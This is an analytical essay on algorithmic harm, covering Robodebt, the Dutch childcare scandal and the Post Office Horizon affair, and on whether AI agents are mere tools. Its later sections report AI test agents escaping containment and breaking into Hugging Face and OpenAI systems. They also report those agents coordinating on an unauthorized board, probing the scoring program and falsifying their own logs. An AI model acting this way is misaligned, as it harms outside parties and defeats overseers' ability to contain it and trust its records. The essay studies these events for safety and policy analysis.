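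Iran is Anastasopoulos and Lian's clearest example of surveillance that failed. After the protests of 2022, its government installed cameras that used AI to detect women who were not wearing the required headscarf, but many women kept defying the rule. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by shooting at the demonstrators and bringing in foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. The use of foreign militias suggests that a ruler who doubts his own soldiers can sometimes find willing people abroad without waiting for machines to replace his soldiers.

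## Whether political and technical failures can be told apart: benefit and accounting systems

The rulers of East Germany, China and Iran wanted to control the people they watched. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, software and officials together ruined thousands of people whom nobody in government had set out to persecute. Each of these last three cases involved some kind of technical fault, a decision by officials to act on what the software produced, and a long failure to correct the error. A case could fairly be called political or technical if one of these factors caused nearly all the damage.

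### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the government pays them less for any fortnight in which they earn more than a small amount. The tax office had only annual figures. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two records to find people it had overpaid. The scheme, which the press called Robodebt, relied on income averaging, which means dividing a person's annual income by 26 and assuming that she earned that amount every fortnight.

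Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

1. The tax office records A$26,000 for her year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
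2. The program divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. It applies that figure to the months when she was on benefit. Someone earning A$1,000 would have lost A$450 of the benefit each fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850.

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed. The tax figure and the division are correct, but the assumption that she earned the money evenly is wrong. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that even earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that when he warned about the method in 2017 he could hardly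 believe officials were using it.

Before Robodebt, the department sometimes used averages, but its officers usually tried to get the real figures from employers first. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the figures themselves. If they did not reply to a letter, or could not produce payslips that might be five years old, the program used the average. Because officers no longer did most of the checking, the department's caseload rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

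A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal Cabinet approved the next year left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, who presented the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

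Officials had many chances to stop Robodebt. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the findings, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that a tribunal had rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts, where a defeat would have settled it for everyone.

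By then the government had demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reports in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In a first settlement, which a court approved in 2021, the government agreed to drop invalid debts and pay A$112 million in interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. News reports often value that settlement at A$1.8 billion, most of which was money the government had wrongly taken or was wrongly demanding.

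The victims' lawyers reopened the case in 2024 after more evidence emerged. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Without averaging, the woman in the example would have received no bill. But it is hard to call averaging a software fault, since the program did what officials told it to do. Her bill depended just as much on the decision to stop checking, because an officer who telephoned her old employer would have learned when she left. The first false bills did not depend on the failure to correct the scheme, but if ministers had ended it in 2016, they would have spared everyone the department billed over the next three years.

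### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. In 2013 the press revealed that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded a crackdown. That year the benefits office began using a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors.

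The model, which Amnesty International described in its 2021 report "Xenophobic Machines", learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It then scored new applications, and those with the highest scores went to officials, who could stop the payments and ask for proof. The officials were not told why a score was high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

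One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreigners living legally in the country could also claim, so a foreign passport was no sign of an error. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also singled out applicants by nationality without the model. According to Amnesty, officials in one investigation requested data on about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants because of suspicions about at most 150 Ghanaians.

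The size of the bills ruined families. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,500 of their payments, the office reclaimed the whole €10,000, not just the missing €500. It also accused thousands of parents of intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in installments. Many lost their savings, jobs or homes.

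The government first expected to compensate about 26,000 families, but by 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. That number doesn't measure the damage the model did, because many of these parents never received a high score from it. They lost their benefits because a fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to all parents who used them.

The all-or-nothing rule was the closest thing to a necessary cause of the families' financial ruin. With proportional repayment, the family in the example would have owed €500, whether a model or an investigator had picked it out. The model affected who received the extra checks, and because it counted nationality against people, it helped put more of the burden on immigrants. Officials had chosen to treat nationality as a warning sign, though nobody had planned to persecute immigrants. In 2022 the government acknowledged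 institutional racism in the tax administration.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly toward one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticized the tax administration the same year. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the same law had allowed proportional repayment. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned a month later, but Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the election two months after that.

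### Horizon and the British Post Office

The British state owns the Post Office, but self-employed "subpostmasters" run most of its branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually made subpostmasters pay the difference and often accused them of theft or false accounting.

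Horizon did malfunction. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen did not move on, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It ended up showing £32,000, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts from a distance without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

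A fault like this does not have to ruin anyone. Fujitsu found that the Dalmellington error had occurred 112 times in five years, and that somebody had corrected the accounts at the time in 108 cases.

Horizon handled enormous numbers of transactions correctly, as the Post Office argued in its defense, but this did not rule out the false shortfalls that Horizon was accused of producing. Suppose a system produces a false shortfall in only one of every 10,000 monthly accounts. With 12,000 branches, that makes about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. A court trying a subpostmaster over one of them needs to know whether error or theft is the more likely cause of that shortfall, and the system's overall accuracy is little help in deciding that.

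English law made it easy to avoid asking whether a failure was political or technical. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 law required prosecutors who used a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant can show that it may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was reliable.

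Subpostmasters could rarely show that Horizon was at fault, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, although she had blamed Horizon and her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

It is unclear how much the presumption contributed. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on the journalism site Post Office Scandal, reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a subpostmaster or in a subpostmaster's defence. It could still have led lawyers to expect that a challenge would fail. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so no independent prosecutor reviewed the evidence. In 2013 one of its legal advisers warned that a Fujitsu engineer had testified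 without disclosing faults he knew about. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions but did not tell the people it had already convicted.

The Post Office then fought the subpostmasters in court. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the victims, said the defense cost more than £100 million of public money (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The authorities wrongly prosecuted about 1,000 people. In May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous, Parliament passed a law that overturned around 900 convictions at once.

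The public inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that managers should have known that Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. It also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Five volumes on how it happened are still to come, and Williams wrote in July that they were "some months away" (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The police are waiting for them before recommending charges, according to another article on Post Office Scandal.

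Most of these convictions required both a false shortfall and a decision to trust it. An older program suggests that the decision was the more persistent problem. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, offline accounting software that came on floppy disks. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too. The Post Office had also prosecuted people based on Capture's figures. It therefore made the same mistake with two programs, and better code in Horizon would not have helped the people already convicted using Capture.

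The Post Office has not entirely changed its approach. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting the first appeals over the pre-Horizon software Capture, even though its chairman has told MPs that legislation should overturn the convictions.

### What is left of the choice between political and technical danger

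Harm can't sensibly be divided into a technical share and a political share when both causes were necessary. For example, a court would not have convicted a subpostmaster because of a software bug if the bug had not existed or if the investigation had been honest. Each cause therefore accounts for 100 percent of the harm, and the two shares add up to more than the whole.

Even the definitions of technical and political danger fit these cases badly. Only Horizon clearly fits technical danger, since Robodebt's program divided incomes as instructed and the Dutch model used nationality because officials had included it. Political danger doesn't fit perfectly either, because officials in all three countries believed, at least at first, that they were recovering money people owed.

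The distinction is still useful for deciding what to fix. Removing nationality from the Dutch model would have made the checks fairer, but families would still have lost €10,000 over €500. In Britain, fewer bugs would have meant fewer false shortfalls, but no large program is free of bugs, so the Post Office also needed a way to investigate subpostmasters' complaints without assuming they were lying. In Australia, requiring an officer to see the actual fortnightly figures before raising a debt would have prevented most of the damage.

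Cantrill's remedy of enforcing existing law has a mixed record. It eventually worked in Australia, where the scheme was illegal and lawsuits helped to end it. In the Netherlands, the courts had approved the harshest rule for years. In Britain, the law of evidence favored the Post Office. Cantrill's claim that a faulty machine does not excuse the people who used it is better supported. The legal commentator Green (2023) argues in *Computer says guilty* that the weakness of the law makes those who prosecuted subpostmasters more culpable, because they knew or should have known how hard it would be for a defendant to answer. The Post Office's current chairman has also said that people "made choices over two decades" that caused the harm.

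AI could make such cases harder to uncover. Averaging is simple enough to check by hand, and Horizon's engineers kept records of known faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who responded to the British government's consultation, point out that even a software expert may struggle to explain an algorithm that keeps learning, let alone a defendant. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to remove the presumption that computers are reliable. According to Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, the minister preferred to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Baroness Kidron objected that presuming a computer to be right makes even less sense now that AI systems invent facts.

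### Whether these harms can be reversed

Someone who worries mainly about loss of control could accept all this and still think it matters less than it seems. Australia ended Robodebt with an announcement, and no software interfered with the shutdown. Governments have refunded debts, overturned convictions and paid compensation. By 30 September 2026, Britain had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. If AI systems escaped human control, there might be nobody left who could switch them off or compensate the people harmed.

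The reply is right that this difference matters. A society can learn from a disaster only if its institutions survive intact, so a smaller chance of an irreversible disaster may deserve more attention than a larger chance of another Robodebt.

But reversal has been far from complete. Compensation cannot bring back people who killed themselves over false debts, and *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) records that some subpostmasters died before theirs arrived. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial claims process that prolonged the victims' suffering. The corrections that did come depended on courts, journalists and opposition politicians. Australia's Royal Commission, for example, was an election promise by the party that replaced the government responsible. A ruler who had used AI to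 concentrate power could remove all of these checks, and then even a harm that was technically easy to reverse would continue because nobody could make him reverse it.

Plans for keeping AI systems under control generally assume that people will act once they see that something is wrong. In all three cases, the software could not resist correction, yet the people responsible for it took years to act on warnings. Three scandals can't show how common such delays are, and Amsterdam shut down its welfare fraud program after a pilot. But the scandals do show that an institution with money and a reputation at stake may defend a faulty system on its own initiative. An AI system that did resist correction would be even harder to correct if its owners were already insisting that it worked.

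## Whether AI is a tool in the sense that a tabulating machine was

Horizon produced shortfalls that nobody at Fujitsu wanted, but it took no action to evade the people who checked the accounts. Cantrill's view that people are the main danger assumes that AI is passive in the same way. In *What punch cards teach us about AI risk* he calls technology a "force-multiplier on humanity", which implies that people supply the force.

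Calling a machine a tool could mean that it does nothing until a person starts it, or that, once running, it does only what a person specified in advance. Both were true of Hollerith's tabulator. However, a person may start an AI system on a task and leave it to work out the steps.

### Tabulators, databases and agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or opening web pages. The model reads its assignment and writes out an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. An agent asked to repair a program may take several hundred such steps, and the person who asked may see only the finished repair.

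| | Tabulating machine | Database | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines each step | A clerk and the wiring | A query or a preset rule | Mostly the model, within an assigned task |
| Kinds of task | Counting and sorting cards | Storing, matching and finding records | Most work done on a computer |
| Labor it replaces | Clerks who tally | Clerks who file and search | People who plan and carry out a job |
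| How to check it | Recount the cards | Read the query and the records | Read logs and written reasoning |

A database can start some actions without a new request. The police platform in Xinjiang sent officers alerts that nobody had individually requested, but its builders had written the rules that triggered them. Anyone who had read those rules could have predicted that heavy electricity use might prompt a police visit. An AI agent's developers can't list its actions and their triggers in this way, because its next step depends on what it comes across.

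The maker of a tabulator could list everything the machine was able to do, but AI developers have to find out what an agent can do by testing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs cybersecurity tests to learn what its models are capable of and which safeguards they need. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate the uses of AI but not the technology itself, since a general system has uses that neither its maker nor its customers have thought of yet.

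The tabulating machine took over tallying and created work for people who punched cards, whereas an AI agent can take over deciding how to get something done. A person making those decisions might stop halfway and ask whether the next step was allowed. Whether an agent stops depends on its training and the limits people have set.

A census official who doubted a tabulating machine's count could recount a drawer of cards by hand. Nobody can check an AI agent by reading the billions of numbers inside its model, though researchers can interpret some of what happens there. But agents, unlike databases, usually write out their reasoning as they work. An investigator can sometimes learn why an agent took a step by reading this text, provided it is complete and reflects what actually produced the action.

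### Cantrill and Shapira on intelligence

An AI agent that leaves its assigned task could still be too weak to do much harm. Cantrill gave several reasons to think so in his 2023 talk. AI has "no arms or legs", as his daughter puts it. To cause extinction, it would have to kill everyone, though people live everywhere from the Arctic to Easter Island, and he expects that they would unite against it. But he relied mainly on the argument that engineering takes more than intelligence.

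Besides the faulty voltage regulator, Cantrill described a network card that started reliably only when the computer reset it twice. The problem had gone unnoticed for years because other computers' startup software happened to reset the card twice. In another case, data kept getting corrupted for no apparent reason. The breakthrough came when someone with less expertise than his colleagues noticed that some of the memory addresses looked alike. Cantrill concluded that programs have no willpower or drive, so they can help engineers but can't do engineering on their own.

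A tweet by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and volunteers for a group that wants to pause AI, had prompted the 2023 podcast episode in which Cantrill and Leventhal attacked "doomers". In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) spent an hour going through the talk. He said its claim was that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to do better than a team of people, and replied, "I completely disagree."

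Much of this dispute depends on what resilience and teamwork mean. A program may have no resilience if that means caring whether your company survives, but it can try an eleventh experiment after ten have failed, which is another meaning of the word, for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The fault in the voltage regulator would be fixed whether or not the program cared about the company.

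In April 2026, Cantrill complained that language models lack the virtue of laziness because work takes them no effort (Willison, 2026). He was worried about bloated software, which people avoid writing partly because their time is short. But the same trait may also lead a model to keep trying to get past a barrier meant to stop it.

Shapira's own case for extinction requires much more than persistence. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) divides it into the claims that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems with human goals, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Cantrill's engineering stories challenge the claim about godlike AI. They don't bear on the claim that even aligned systems would lead to disaster, which someone could accept while thinking of AI as an obedient tool.

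### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the test, ExploitGym, the agents had to obtain a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. They got around both restrictions, set up an unauthorized message board and reached Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI, no human directed any of this.

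OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might produce information the other agents could use.

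In 2023 Cantrill said, "I don't see AI having teamwork", and he thought programs lacked the qualities that experiments require. The July agents never had to make a physical object, but they are strong evidence against both claims, at least for work done entirely in software.

The agents were also wasteful. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents already had the hidden text through a shortcut, but their reasoning assumed that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI also stresses the search for ready-made answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an answer was obtained, so the agents did not raise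 their scores by breaking into another company.

The episode differs most from a bug like Horizon's in that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the assignment. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

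Nobody has found malice in this. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. These agents were not carrying out anyone's hidden plan, unlike an AI built to be secretly loyal to a coup plotter. But harm doesn't require malice. In a remark that Willison reprints, Cantrill once compared the software billionaire Larry Ellison to a lawnmower, which doesn't hate you but will cut off your hand if you put it in.

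Around the end of July, it became known that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had carried out what Willison calls "accidental cyberattacks" during testing. This makes it less likely that the behavior came from something peculiar to OpenAI's models, though at both companies it occurred in tests rather than in ordinary use.

### Runaway systems or careless people

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI was simply negligent. He writes that millions of programmers use agents with few problems, but OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He blames the company's obsession with superintelligence,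 and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Much of OpenAI's account supports him. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its customers. When it later added its usual instructions and controls, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It had programs that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

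OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with the right software around it, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's barriers were stronger.

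OpenAI tested with weaker safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Carmakers crash cars for a similar reason, but they do it behind a wall. A developer that removes safeguards inside a test likewise needs the barrier around the test to hold.

Others see the break-in mainly as evidence about the systems. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" and adds that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Powerful models are a more flattering explanation for a company than carelessness, but OpenAI also admits to failures in its safeguards and response.

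These readings are compatible. If a zookeeper leaves a cage unlocked and a tiger escapes, the keeper is to blame, but the escape also depended on the tiger's ability to move by itself. A tabulator can't do that, so it doesn't need to be contained. Newport explains well why no one stopped the agents, but much less well why hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to their assignment. The self-driving cars in his comparison might crash, but they wouldn't leave the road to find out how the judges were scoring the contest.

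The reason may lie in training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced them. If so, people gave the agents this tendency unintentionally, and the danger is technical but has a human cause. The outside investigators could not test that explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, long after the training run began. They spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say the redactions removed almost nothing important to their conclusions.

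METR now wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The episode also exposes a gap in Cantrill's remedy. The main American law against hacking applies to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in. A victim could try to sue for negligence instead. That would put responsibility on people, as Cantrill wants, but a court would have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer takes against its own agents, with little established practice to go by.

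### From unauthorized action to extinction

The July incident shows that AI agents can take serious actions that nobody authorized, but not that human extinction is likely. It does not even fully meet the definition of loss of control, which requires that people cannot correct or stop the systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert led its staff to the agents, and there is no sign that the agents resisted. They had continued for eleven days mainly because nobody was watching closely enough.

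At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people, but a falsified record misleads a human reader just as well. A developer that relies on logs to catch unauthorized actions therefore has to protect the logs from the agents.

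On his podcast on 27 July, Cantrill discussed the summer's accidental attacks, a few days after OpenAI admitted its part in them. The remarks Willison transcribed from the episode are about biological weapons. Cantrill said it was "so easy to be overcome with fear" when people claim that AI can provide such weapons without explaining how, and he asked to hear from a biologist or someone with experience of these weapons.

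In September, Cantrill went further in a post called "The contagion of fear". He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that many of the company's researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cantrill objected that Coxon was not an expert on critical infrastructure, biological weapons or extinction, and that people who raise an alarm have to justify it.

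Cantrill is right to ask for a mechanism. Breaking into a company that hosts AI models is far from shutting off a country's water, and further still from killing everyone in it. But hacking is a less speculative example than it was in 2023, since AI agents have now broken into real companies without being asked to. His demand for expertise applies to people who play down the risk as well as to those who warn of it. In his 2023 talk, he argued that novel biological weapons would be too hard for AI to make, then admitted shortly afterward that he couldn't really speak to the subject.

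### When a precedent is the wrong guide

"Tool" is one of many analogies for AI. In a 2023 literature review, "AI is Like…", the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them, including brains, animals and weapons. He argued that these analogies shape policy because they affect which problems lawmakers notice and which existing rules judges apply.

If an AI agent is legally like a tool, a victim usually has to show that the user was careless, so Newport's charge of negligence is crucial. If it is like an escaped tiger, carelessness may not matter, because the common law generally makes the keeper of a dangerous wild animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. OpenAI's legal position on the July break-in would therefore be quite different depending on which comparison applies.

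Courts have relied on misleading analogies before. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled that government agents who tapped a telephone line had not conducted a search, because they had not entered anybody's home or office. The comparison with a physical search left out the private conversation the agents were after. The Court did not abandon that reasoning until 1967.

A precedent is most useful when the cause of the old harm is also present in the new case. The Dutch population register helped the Germans because it held people's current addresses, and a list of addresses is just as dangerous when an AI system reads it instead of a clerk. The register does not help predict whether an AI agent will stay within its task, because a card index does not carry out tasks.

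In "Autonomous Weapons and the Limits of Analogy" (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considered whether the law could treat weapons that choose their own targets like ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers or animals used in war. She argued that the comparison to ordinary weapons understates how independently they can act, and that the other comparisons overstate it. She concluded that they need additional law. AI agents present much the same problem, because they are more independent than a database but can't be sued or sent to prison as an employee can.

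Without a close precedent, one option is to borrow from different precedents for different parts of the problem. The history of registers is a guide to which data an agent should be able to see, and accident investigation to what should happen after a break-in. Another option is to start with strong containment and relax it as evidence comes in. Biologists did this with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. The American rules that followed became looser over the next several years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

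That example is also limited, because a bacterium behaves the same way whether or not anyone has published the safety test. Some of the July agents had found the paper describing ExploitGym online and planned their actions around the scoring method it described. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a bacterium, so developers also need to watch what agents do in ordinary use, where there is no score to aim for.
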